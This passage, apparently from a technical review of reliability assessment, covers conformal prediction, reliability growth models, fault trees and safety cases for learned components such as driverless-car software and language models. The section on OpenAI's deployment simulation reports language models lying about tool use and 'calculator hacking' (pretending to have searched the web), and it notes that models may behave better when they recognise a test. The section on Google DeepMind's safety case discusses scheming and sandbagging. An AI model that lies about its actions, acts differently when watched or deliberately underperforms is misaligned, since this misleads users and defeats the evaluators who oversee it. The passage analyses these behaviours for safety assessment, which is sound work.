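The guaranteed probability is also an average over possible draws of the held-out cases. With 99 cases and a 90% guarantee, there is about a 6% chance of drawing cases that give a component whose prediction sets contain the right answer less than 85% of the time. Learn then Test instead caps the chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the error limit.

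### The cost of rare errors

The position k must be no larger than n, because there are only n held-out scores. This requires

$$(n+1)(1-\alpha) \le n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha \ge \frac{1}{n+1}$$

For a smaller α, the method sets q to infinity and returns every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. An informative guarantee of one error in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 labelled cases.

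This requires a third as many examples as the three million failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence, but it supports a different claim. With α = 1/(n + 1), q is the highest held-out score. If the scores vary continuously, there is a 37% chance that the true error rate of the resulting sets is above α. The bound that holds with 95% confidence is again about 3/n.

When the component can abstain, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on its failure probability still requires 30,000 failure-free tests, and only accepted answers count towards that total. If the component accepts half of its demands, testing takes 60,000 demands, although the rejected ones need no labels if the threshold is already fixed.

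### A judge that can search or abstain

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built a system in which a language model judges whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's confidence score meets a threshold, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web and runs the judge again with the top three results. If the new score falls short of a second threshold, the system abstains. They set both thresholds from labelled cases.

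The researchers took 2,000 questions from each of four collections and repeatedly split them at random, using half to set the thresholds and half for testing. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3-8B, as both judge and answerer, with a limit of 20% on the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

| Questions | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Observed error with search | Coverage with search, corrected |
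|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |

Searching for evidence greatly increased coverage, while asking the judge to check its verdict without new evidence barely helped. But the main results come from trying every pair of thresholds on the same data and choosing the passing pair with the highest coverage. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only for a pair fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a pair chosen this way. The last column corrects for this selection, and only its thresholds have the proven 95% guarantee.

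Badshah and colleagues prefer the uncorrected thresholds because the observed error stayed within the limit. However, the table shows averages over 100 splits, and an average error of 18% does not establish that the error was below 20% in at least 95% of them. They also point out that the Bonferroni correction is very loose here, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases. Choosing the pair on part of the labelled data and checking it on the rest would probably lose less coverage on NQ-Open.

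A 20% error limit is also high for most uses. With a 5% limit, even the uncorrected method accepted only 12% of verdicts on TriviaQA and almost none elsewhere. The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct, but they came from another language model that compared answers with references and may have made mistakes.

The guarantee assumes that the search engine will keep returning evidence of the same quality. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches on two collections about three months later. More than half of the pages had changed, but the error stayed within the limit. This is encouraging for web searches on settled facts, though it is little evidence that the limit would hold if the questions themselves changed.

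### Adapting to changing data

When the data change, held-out cases and new ones are no longer exchangeable, and the conformal guarantee lapses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the method after every demand. If $\alpha_t$ is the error level in use at step t, and $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, the update is

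$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

A miss lowers the level and makes the next set larger, while a success raises it slightly. The step size γ controls the speed. If the level falls below zero, the method returns every answer and cannot miss, so the level never goes far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the updates then shows that, for any data whatever,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

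With α = 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, the right-hand side is 18 percentage points after 1,000 demands and 0.18 percentage points after 100,000. In tests on predicting how much stock prices would vary, the fixed method missed far too often for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to its target over two-year windows.

The formula limits the number of misses but not when they occur. Suppose a car repeatedly meets 23 demands in fog and then 207 in clear weather, and every set misses in fog but none misses in clear weather. The error rate over each cycle is then exactly 10%, and the level returns to its starting value, so the long-run guarantee holds even though the component always fails in fog.

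The guarantee has almost no practical value when the target error rate is very low. With a target of one in a million and the same step size, a single miss makes the method return every possible answer for about the next million demands. The method also needs to be given the right answer after each demand, and once a car has braked, that answer is often impossible to determine.

Holding the long-run error rate very close to its target can make the prediction sets worse. If each set has exactly a 10% chance of missing, the number of misses in 10,000 demands typically differs from 1,000 by about 30 through chance alone. A method that keeps the total closer to 1,000 has to become too cautious after a run of misses and not cautious enough after a run of successes. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that this harm is unavoidable once the permitted deviation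 in the error rate shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of demands. With a looser requirement, a single method can satisfy the long-run limit on any data and still perform about as well as ordinary conformal prediction when the data distribution does not change.

### The fallback's share of the risk

Abstaining passes the hardest demands to the fallback, whose errors count too. If c is the coverage, $r_a$ the error among accepted cases and $r_f$ the fallback's error on the cases it receives, the failure probability of the whole system is

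$$p = c\,r_a + (1-c)\,r_f$$

Suppose a customer-support model answers 90% of requests and gets 0.1% of those wrong, while staff handle the rest and get 5% of those wrong. The whole system fails on 0.59% of requests, and the staff account for 85% of the failures. An assessor who used the staff's error rate on ordinary requests, say 1%, would estimate the system's failure rate at 0.19%.

The fallback therefore needs its own test on the cases it receives. A thousand requests provide only about 100 of these, and even if the staff make no errors on them, the 95% upper bound on their error rate is 3%. That adds 0.3 percentage points to the bound for the whole system. Badshah and colleagues' design sends uncertain verdicts to "human review", but they did not implement that step, so their results cover only the accepted verdicts.

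A stricter threshold reduces failures only if the fallback makes fewer errors than the model on the additional cases. If the model is wrong on 3% of answers with scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and the staff would be wrong on 5% of the same requests, handing these requests to the staff makes the system less reliable, although the error rate among accepted cases falls. The fallback's error rate may also depend on its workload. If a new product confuses the model and the share of requests handed over rises from 10% to 30%, the staff have three times as many to answer and may get a larger share of them wrong.

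## Checking whether reliability estimates come true

It takes many claims with known outcomes to check whether bounds stated with 95% confidence hold about 95% of the time. If an assessor's bounds hold only 90% of the time, a check needs about 170 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a calibrated assessor. Few assessors make that many claims. Checking is easier for a single product that fails often, because every failure tests another prediction.

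### Predicting the next failure

Reliability growth models, which follow a product while developers repair it, predict the time to the next failure as a whole probability distribution. Let $\hat F_j(t)$ be the predicted probability that failure j arrives within time t of the previous one. When the failure arrives after time $t_j$, the assessor calculates

$$u_j = \hat F_j(t_j)$$

If the predictions are right, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a tenth of the values should lie below 0.1 and half below 0.5. A *u-plot* shows the share of values at or below each level, and for calibrated predictions it stays close to the diagonal. If a model is too optimistic, failures arrive earlier than it predicts, so the values cluster near zero and the plot rises above the diagonal.

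The *prequential likelihood* measures how well a series of predictions did overall. It is the product of the probability densities $\hat f_j(t_j)$ that the model assigned to the observed times to failure. To compare models A and B, the assessor computes the ratio of their densities at each failure and keeps a running product of these ratios.

In the invented example below, both models predict exponentially distributed distances between a car's failures, and A's predicted mean is always twice B's.

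| Miles to failure | Mean predicted by A | u for A | Mean predicted by B | u for B | Density ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 0.18 | 100 | 0.33 | 1.64 |
| 210 | 240 | 0.58 | 120 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 90 | 280 | 0.27 | 140 | 0.47 | 1.45 |
| 130 | 320 | 0.33 | 160 | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| 310 | 360 | 0.58 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

All of A's values are below 0.6, which suggests that A is optimistic, but five values from a calibrated model would all be that low about 8% of the time. The ratios multiply to 2.2 in favour of B. This is weak evidence after five failures, but if the pattern continued for 50 failures, the product would be about 3,000.

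The u-plot can miss errors that cancel. A model that is too optimistic for the first hundred failures and too pessimistic for the next hundred may have a plot close to the diagonal. The prequential likelihood penalises both errors, but it only ranks the models against each other, so the best of them may still be poor.

### Learning from past errors

An assessor can also use the u-plot to correct later predictions. If G(u) is the share of past values at or below u, the *recalibrated* prediction is

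$$\hat F_j^{*}(t) = G\bigl(\hat F_j(t)\bigr)$$

Suppose model A's predicted mean is always twice the true one. Three quarters of the failures then occur before A's predicted median. With a long enough record, recalibration raises the predicted probability of a failure by that point from 50% to 75%, and moves the predicted median to the point by which A's predicted probability of a failure was 29%. If A predicts a mean of 400 miles, recalibration lowers the predicted median from 277 miles to 139, the true median.

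The correction uses only earlier failures, so the next failure is still a fair test of it. The correction helps only if the model keeps making the same kind of error. Brocklehurst's thesis *Software reliability prediction* (1995) reports that some growth models predict poorly on every data set and that the accuracy of the others varies from one data set to the next, so nobody can choose the right one beforehand. It recommends applying several models to each product, recalibrating them all and using whichever has predicted best so far.

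There is less evidence for these tools than their age suggests. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, Jones (2025) objects to Littlewood that the u-plot still needs to be validated on larger data sets, and Littlewood agrees that published data remain scarce. Small data sets make miscalibration harder to detect. With 20 predictions, even a perfectly calibrated model's plot strays from the diagonal by more than 0.29 one time in twenty, whereas with 500 predictions that distance falls to 0.06.

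### Waymo's disengagements

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests. They counted each of the 528 *disengagements*, when control passed from the car to its human driver, as a failure.

The u-plots showed that most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Recalibration greatly reduced this bias for most of them and brought their predictions closer together, though it made the best-calibrated model slightly too pessimistic. One recalibrated model remained more optimistic than the rest, and its prequential likelihood fell behind that of four others after the 400th disengagement. Those four gave similar predictions, with a median distance to the next disengagement of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

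The 528 predictions made the check look more detailed than it was, because Waymo had reported only monthly totals. Zhao and colleagues placed the disengagements at random within each month's mileage, and repeated this to see whether the placement mattered. Random placement made the simulated gaps within a month independent, so the u-plots could not show whether real disengagements came in clusters, for instance on rainy days. The results mainly show how well the models followed a trend over 51 monthly totals.

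A good forecast of disengagements does not predict accidents, because a disengagement depends on the driver as well as the car. Zhao and colleagues point out that better driving software may make drivers more trusting and less alert, so that they fail to take over when they should. Disengagements would then fall while the remaining cases became more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues add that judging companies by the number of disengagements encourages them to reduce that number instead of accidents.

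Some disengagements prevent a crash and many are routine. To separate them, Waymo (2020) simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and listed the predicted collisions along with the real ones. This is closer to what an assessor needs, but it depends on simulation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has proposed replacing disengagement reports with measures such as police notices of traffic violations. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules also defines a measure of system failures relevant to driving, which stakeholders wanted so that companies would not have to report routine handovers.

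Even an excellent record of forecasts is not enough for safety decisions, which depend on the prediction made after the latest software change. That change may have made the product much worse, and a growth model cannot reflect this until the next failure. Littlewood notes that the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit, and that a good record of earlier repairs does not justify high confidence in the latest one.

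### Counting coverage in simulations

In a simulation, the true failure rate is known because the experimenter chooses it. The experimenter simulates a set of tests, calculates the bound and records whether it lies above the true rate. After thousands of repetitions, the share of correct bounds is the *coverage*. With 10,000 repetitions and a coverage near 95%, its standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with simulated evaluations.

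For simple bounds, the coverage can be calculated directly. The table gives it for three 95% upper bounds, each based on 10,000 independent tests.

| True failure rate | Clopper–Pearson | Beta(½, ½) prior | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 96% | 96% | 88% |

Experimenters therefore have to check coverage at many failure rates, since a method may do well at one and badly at the next. With the Beta(½, ½) prior, a test without failures gives a bound of 1.9 in 10,000. A component whose true rate is 2 in 10,000 has a 14% chance of passing every test, and the bound is then slightly too low. If experimenters instead draw the true rates from the same prior that the method uses, exactly 95% of the bounds will be correct whatever the prior, so the experiment can reveal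 programming errors but not a poorly chosen prior.

These experiments also usually generate data that satisfy the method's assumptions. Suppose the 10,000 tests are really 500 conversations of 20 responses, and each conversation either fails throughout or succeeds throughout. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, there is a 37% chance that no conversation fails. In that case, an assessor who treats the responses as independent claims that the failure rate is at most 0.03%, which is too low, so the coverage of the Clopper–Pearson bound drops to 63%. A useful experiment includes such violations, made as strong as they might be in practice.

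Real outputs are a more realistic test than simulated ones. For example, Kim and colleagues' check against stored answers to word problems shows whether a method works when failures cluster as they do in real outputs. It can't show whether the stored questions resemble those that users will ask.

### Estimates before release and failures afterwards

Only later use can test the whole chain behind a reliability estimate, including the operational profile. For ordinary software, Littlewood reports that later use has confirmed some predictions from representative testing. For learned components, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) compares predictions with later use in detail.

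The method takes real, de-identified conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A language-model grader counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the rates it finds are the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the forecasts with about 700,000 conversations from March 2026. The table gives the rates for six categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

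| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error in the study.

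We can check calibration against the full set of results. Suppose OpenAI had based each forecast on 200,000 replies, about the number of GPT-5.2 conversations available, and turned it into an ordinary 95% upper bound. The actual rate would have been below the bound in only 11 of the 20 categories. Such a bound allows for the limited number of replies, but most of the error had other causes. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations, the largest errors remained, so these errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real service, such as how tools behaved, and less from changes in what users asked.

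Multiplying every forecast by four would have covered 19 of the 20 categories. This is a crude form of recalibration, and because the factor comes from the same results, it would need to be tested on the next model.

The forecasts were better at predicting direction. In 13 cases across three releases, a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common and OpenAI also had results from its usual test of difficult prompts. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's rate forecasts were no better on average, measured by likelihood, than assuming no change from the previous model. They did better in 11 of 20 categories, but a few large errors cancelled out this advantage.

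The timing slightly weakens the test, because the researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved the method and registered new ones after it, though before looking at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not outperform the assumption of no change either. The same grader judged both the simulated and the real replies, so the comparison would not reveal misbehaviour that the grader overlooks.

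Outside researchers seldom have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. For a misbehaviour seen ten times in 100,000 replies, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of only about a factor of two in either direction. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, where the model uses tools over many steps, because WildChat contains little such work.

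An estimate may also fail to come true because the tests are recognisable as tests. Williams and colleagues used a detector based on GPT-5.2, which labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations but only 5.4% of those from real use. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a traditional evaluation underestimates its failure rate, and more tests of the same kind will not correct this.

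Comparisons with later use also cover only the components that someone decided to release. In the earlier example of 1,000 submitted components, anyone checking only those that passed would find five in six claims false, even though the method was valid. A fair check of the method has to include the rejected components. Checking only the released ones measures how often the claims about released components are true, which probably matters more to users.

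### How far to trust expert judgement

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from beliefs that people supply, so its results depend on how well calibrated those people are. Littlewood notes that the safety records of civil aircraft in service have borne out engineers' earlier claims, but that equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. He also cites a 1986 study by Henrion and Fischhoff, which found that physicists tended to be overconfident, both individually and as a community. An engineer judging an untested component often has less to work from than physicists estimating physical constants, who have measurements.

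In the running example, 830 failure-free demands were enough for 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000, given 90% prior confidence in the target of 1 in 10,000. If such prior beliefs are overconfident and prove correct only 70% of the time, those 830 demands guarantee only 83% confidence, and reaching 95% takes about 2,330.

*Structured elicitation* is a set procedure for obtaining such probabilities. In one established version, Roger Cooke's "classical model", the analyst first asks experts for ranges on questions whose answers the analyst already knows. If an expert's 90% ranges contain only five of ten true values, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a calibrated expert's ranges would contain five or fewer only about once in 600 times. The analyst then gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both well calibrated and narrow.

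Experts' estimates can be weighted by their measured record rather than their reputation, but the record has to concern similar questions. Known failure rates mostly come from components that failed often enough for someone to count the failures. An expert who judges rates near 1 in 100 well may still be poor at judging rates near 1 in 10,000, particularly for a new kind of learned component. Changing the weights also cannot remove an error that all the experts share.

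### Rates too low to check

Suppose a company claims that its product fails once in a billion hours, and 1,000 copies run day and night for ten years, or about 88 million hours in total. If the claim is true, there is a 92% chance that none will fail. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance is still 42%. A decade without failures is therefore only 2.2 times as likely under the claimed rate as under the higher one.

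A whole industry can learn more. If a hundred such products all met their claims, they would have about nine failures between them in ten years, so a much larger number would show that the claims were too optimistic on average. This check would take a decade, by which time most of the learned components would probably have changed, and it could not show which products met their claims.

Trust in a claimed failure rate this low has to come from how accurate the method has been at higher rates and from evidence for its assumptions. For instance, checking extreme-value forecasts against larger samples shows how well they extrapolate, but only over the range checked.

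Assessors can have a good record on higher failure rates and still make an error that matters only at lower ones. Suppose they have a 1% chance of overlooking a kind of failure that occurs once in a million hours. This makes no visible difference to claims of 1 failure in 1,000 hours, so a long record of such claims would look perfect. But it adds 1% of one in a million to the expected failure rate. That is 1 in 100 million, ten times the total allowed by a claim of 1 in a billion. To support that claim, the assessors would have to show that their chance of overlooking such a failure was well below 0.1%, and their record at 1 in 1,000 provides almost no evidence of that.

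## What the numbers can support in a safety decision

Test data usually bound the failure rate of one component, but the decision to put a driverless car on the road depends on the safety of the whole car. Dong and colleagues connect the two by identifying the ways the system could cause harm and drawing a *fault tree* for each, a diagram of the component failures that would lead to it. They use the trees to divide the tolerable risk among the components, and later to combine the components' measured failure rates into a rate for the system. They suggest setting the tolerable risk so that the system must be at least as safe as existing systems without machine learning, or as people doing the same task.

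Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for stop signs. A safety analysis sets how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. Together with the number of signs along the way, this limit gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The car films each sign many times as it approaches, so the final requirement is that the component must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres.

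Whether requiring the component to detect signs in 95% of frames is strict enough depends on how the misses are distributed. Suppose the car films each sign in 20 frames and stops if the component detects it in at least ten. If every frame has an independent 5% chance of a miss, the car fails to stop at about five signs in 10 billion. Now suppose the component detects 19 of every 20 signs in all their frames, but never detects the twentieth because a branch half hides it. The component still meets the 95% requirement, but the car fails to stop at 5% of signs. An assessor therefore has to count missed signs as well as missed frames.

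### Redundant components that fail together

Where harm requires two components to fail at once, a fault tree that treats them as independent multiplies their failure probabilities. This is unsafe if both find the same inputs hard. Let $\theta_1(x)$ and $\theta_2(x)$ be the chances that each fails on demand x, and suppose that neither failure affects the other once x is given. Averaged over real use, the chance that both fail is

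$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 1,000. Each detector's misses all occur in the 1% of images it finds hard, where it misses 10% of people.

| Relation between the two detectors | Chance that both miss a person |
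|---|---|
| Misses independent over all images | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Same hard images, misses independent within them | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both miss exactly the same people | 1 in 1,000 |
| No image hard for both | 0 |

Two networks trained on the same photographs, with the same labelling mistakes, probably belong in the second or third row. A camera paired with a radar may do better, because darkness affects only the camera.

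*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) discusses Hatton's 1997 analysis of Knight and Leveson's experiment on ordinary software, which used separately written programs. A majority vote among three programs improved reliability by a factor of five to nine on average, which is useful but much less than if the programs had failed independently. Using separate teams also does not protect against a mistake in the requirements they all receive.

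As with redundant programs, the assessor has to count joint failures directly. After 3,000 shared demands with no joint failure, the 95% upper bound on the joint failure rate is 0.1%, whereas multiplying two separate bounds of 0.1% would give one in a million from the same amount of testing. The miss rate of the driverless car's safety monitor likewise has to be measured on the dangerous manoeuvres that this car's planning software proposes, because the monitor and the planning software may misread the same scenes.

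### Doubt about the assumptions

Each bound also depends on assumptions, for example that the tests followed the operational profile and that the oracle caught every failure. Suppose there is a 95% probability that a bound is correct if its assumptions hold, and the assessor is 90% confident that they do. Then

$$P(\text{bound correct}) \;\ge\; 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$$

The assessor can guarantee only about 86% confidence. More tests of the same kind can raise the first factor towards 1, but they can't raise the guarantee above 90%. The probability that the bound is correct may be higher than the guarantee, because the bound can be correct even when an assumption is false. An assessor who can't estimate how likely that is has to assume the bound is wrong whenever an assumption is false, as in the earlier worst case for a doubtful claim.

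Extra testing can make up for only a small doubt about the assumptions behind an estimate. An assessor with no doubts and a uniform prior needs about 3,000 failure-free tests to be at least 95% confident that a component fails at most once in 1,000 demands. With a 4% doubt about the assumptions, the assessor needs about 4,560. With a 5% doubt, no number of tests is enough, and checking the assumptions is a better use of effort.

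### Where test statistics enter a safety case

A *safety case* organises the evidence about a system into an explicit argument that it is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, which are statements that are either true or false; evidence, which establishes facts; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

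A developer might claim that the safety monitor misses at most one in 1,000 dangerous manoeuvres in city driving, based on a test of 3,000 dangerous situations without a miss. Statistics justify inferring the bound from that record. The developer must also show that the situations resemble those on the road, that the oracle would have detected a miss, that the car runs the software version tested, and that one in 1,000 is strict enough for the car as a whole. Each of these needs its own evidence, such as traffic records or a trial in which testers plant known failures.

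*Assurance 2.0*, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires assessors to search for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. An unresolved defeater leaves the main claim unsupported, however high the probabilities of the other steps. Assessors check the logic first, then estimate their confidence in each part and combine the estimates.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They examined the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven parts, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the claim, each part needed about 99.3% confidence, whether they multiplied the confidences or added the doubts. Barrett and colleagues consider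 that level very hard to reach, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

Multiplying the confidence in each part of an argument assumes that the parts are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby describe adding up the doubts as making the same assumption, but it gives a valid minimum for the overall confidence however the parts are related. Addition is therefore safer when several parts depend on the same team or data. Both methods give a lower score to an argument with every step written out than to a vague one that leaves the same steps unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby advise caution with the absolute figures. The calculation is more useful for finding which doubt matters most.

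Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for the most advanced AI models rely too heavily on tests at the point of release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests are only one step. They are right that such safety cases are missing evidence. But good development does not by itself give a failure rate, and there is little record of which development practices lower the failure rate of learned components.

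Companies that build products on someone else's language model have even less evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that the developers of these models do not supply component safety cases for customers to use in their own safety cases.

### What the standards ask for

For cars, the main document on AI components is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. The first edition, published in December 2024, is still current, though ISO lists it as due for revision. According to its introduction, AI uses vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, and the document includes guidance on combining quantitative targets with qualitative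 arguments.

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this has not been done for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. A developer of such a car could therefore follow the guidance and still have no justified error rate to test against.

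UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, also requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which added lorries. According to the standard's scope, as quoted by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and design teams are expected to add to its lists of points to consider. Meeting every listed point would therefore not show that a claimed failure rate is low enough.

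Older standards differ on whether software should be given a failure rate. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, includes an optional table of the failure-free experience needed for each safety level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table, in which the strictest level for systems that act on demand covers failure probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and requires 300,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence. The 3/n rule gives this number for the stricter end of the range. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, instead sets development practices for each level of criticality and warns that the level does not imply a failure rate.

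Daniels and Tudor report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will not accept good development practice as the only protection against a shared fault that could disable all flight controls. The agency's position is about flight controls in general, not machine learning, but the reason for it applies at least as strongly to two networks trained on similar data.

### When the claim is that a model lacks a capability

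Tests of general-purpose models often have to support a different kind of claim, that a model cannot do something dangerous. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Evaluations on *proxy tasks*, simpler tasks that stand in for the real danger, suggested that Gemini had neither.

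For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the argument. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on the tasks, but only weak support for the stronger claims that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. In nine of the eleven awareness tasks, the model had to realise that it needed to change a configuration file, so the set amounted to far fewer than eleven independent tests. A model could also fail these tasks because it used tools badly, and most of them covered only a single session. Google DeepMind had also not ruled out *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse than it could.

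A failed task is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if a model with the ability would rarely fail it. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a model has the ability, and that a model without it always fails the tests. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the model lacks the ability to 95%. If a model with the ability would fail half the time, because the tests are narrow or the model deliberately underperforms, the probability rises only to 67%. The reviewers did not publish figures like these because they considered such estimates too subjective and the tasks too closely related. Repeating the tasks would make the observed pass rate more precise but would not show which of the two cases applies.

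The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires great stealth. Their first example is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 although nobody was hiding anything. This is a good counterexample to the idea that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. Their second example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in its release decision. Their criticism of the evidence holds regardless, but it does not show that Gemini had the abilities in question.

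### The dispute over numbers

Engineers who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about whether to use it in safety decisions. Littlewood and Strigini defend using probabilities because nobody ever knows for certain that a system meets its reliability limit. Doubts about the data, the assumptions and the reasoning exist whether or not anyone writes them down, and probability lets engineers express them on one scale. They count it as a benefit if the calculation shows before release that the grounds for confidence are weak. They add that even a dispute about which development practices are better is about which ones make accidents rarer, so it can't be settled without probabilities.

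Littlewood and Strigini say that some practitioners they respect reject reliability figures for design faults as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. These practitioners would rather improve development and checking without attaching numbers to the result. Daniels and Tudor give the best examples in support of this objection. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before failing on 29 February 2020.

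For those 1,460 days without failure, the usual calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.2% per day. The long-run rate is one day in 1,461, or about 0.07%, so the bound is correct. But it bounds the average rate over all days, and does not show that the program is certain to fail the next day or that every copy will fail together. A reviewer who checked the date calculations could have found the fault at once. This is a strong argument for inspection, but inspection helps less with a learned component, which has no such lines of code to check.

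A third group accepts that the required figures cannot be demonstrated and concludes that regulators should certify the development process instead. They cite the limits that Littlewood and Strigini described in 1993. Their best argument is that a regulator can check whether a developer reviewed the requirements and ran the prescribed tests, but cannot check a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The good safety record of airliners with software developed in this way also supports their view, but that software is conventional and has detailed specifications, so the record is weak evidence for learned components.

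Better records would do more to settle the dispute than further argument. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry has not collected them, even on basic matters such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. A useful record would list the practices used to develop each component, any bound claimed before release, and the failures in later use. If the process standards work, components developed to stricter levels should fail less often in comparable use. If people deceive themselves when they use numbers, far more than one in twenty of the bounds claimed at 95% confidence should prove wrong, especially where the targets were strictest. If probabilities express doubt well, claims made with more confidence should prove right more often.

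Such a comparison is feasible for moderate failure rates. If a stricter process halved the share of components that miss their target, from 20% to 10%, about 200 components under each process would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with later use, described in the previous section, already offers evidence for both sides. Ordinary 95% bounds would have held in only 11 of 20 categories, which supports the warning about self-deception. But OpenAI found the errors because its forecasts were numbers it could compare with what happened.

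For the rarest failures, no such record will exist in time, and the requirements have become stricter. Sizewell B's protection system needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and by 2011 a proposed British reactor needed 10⁻⁹. When the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options for society: do without the system, deploy it while admitting limited confidence that it meets the requirement, or set a less strict requirement at first. Choosing among these is a political decision about acceptable risk, and Littlewood and Strigini want it made openly instead of through a technical claim that the evidence cannot support.
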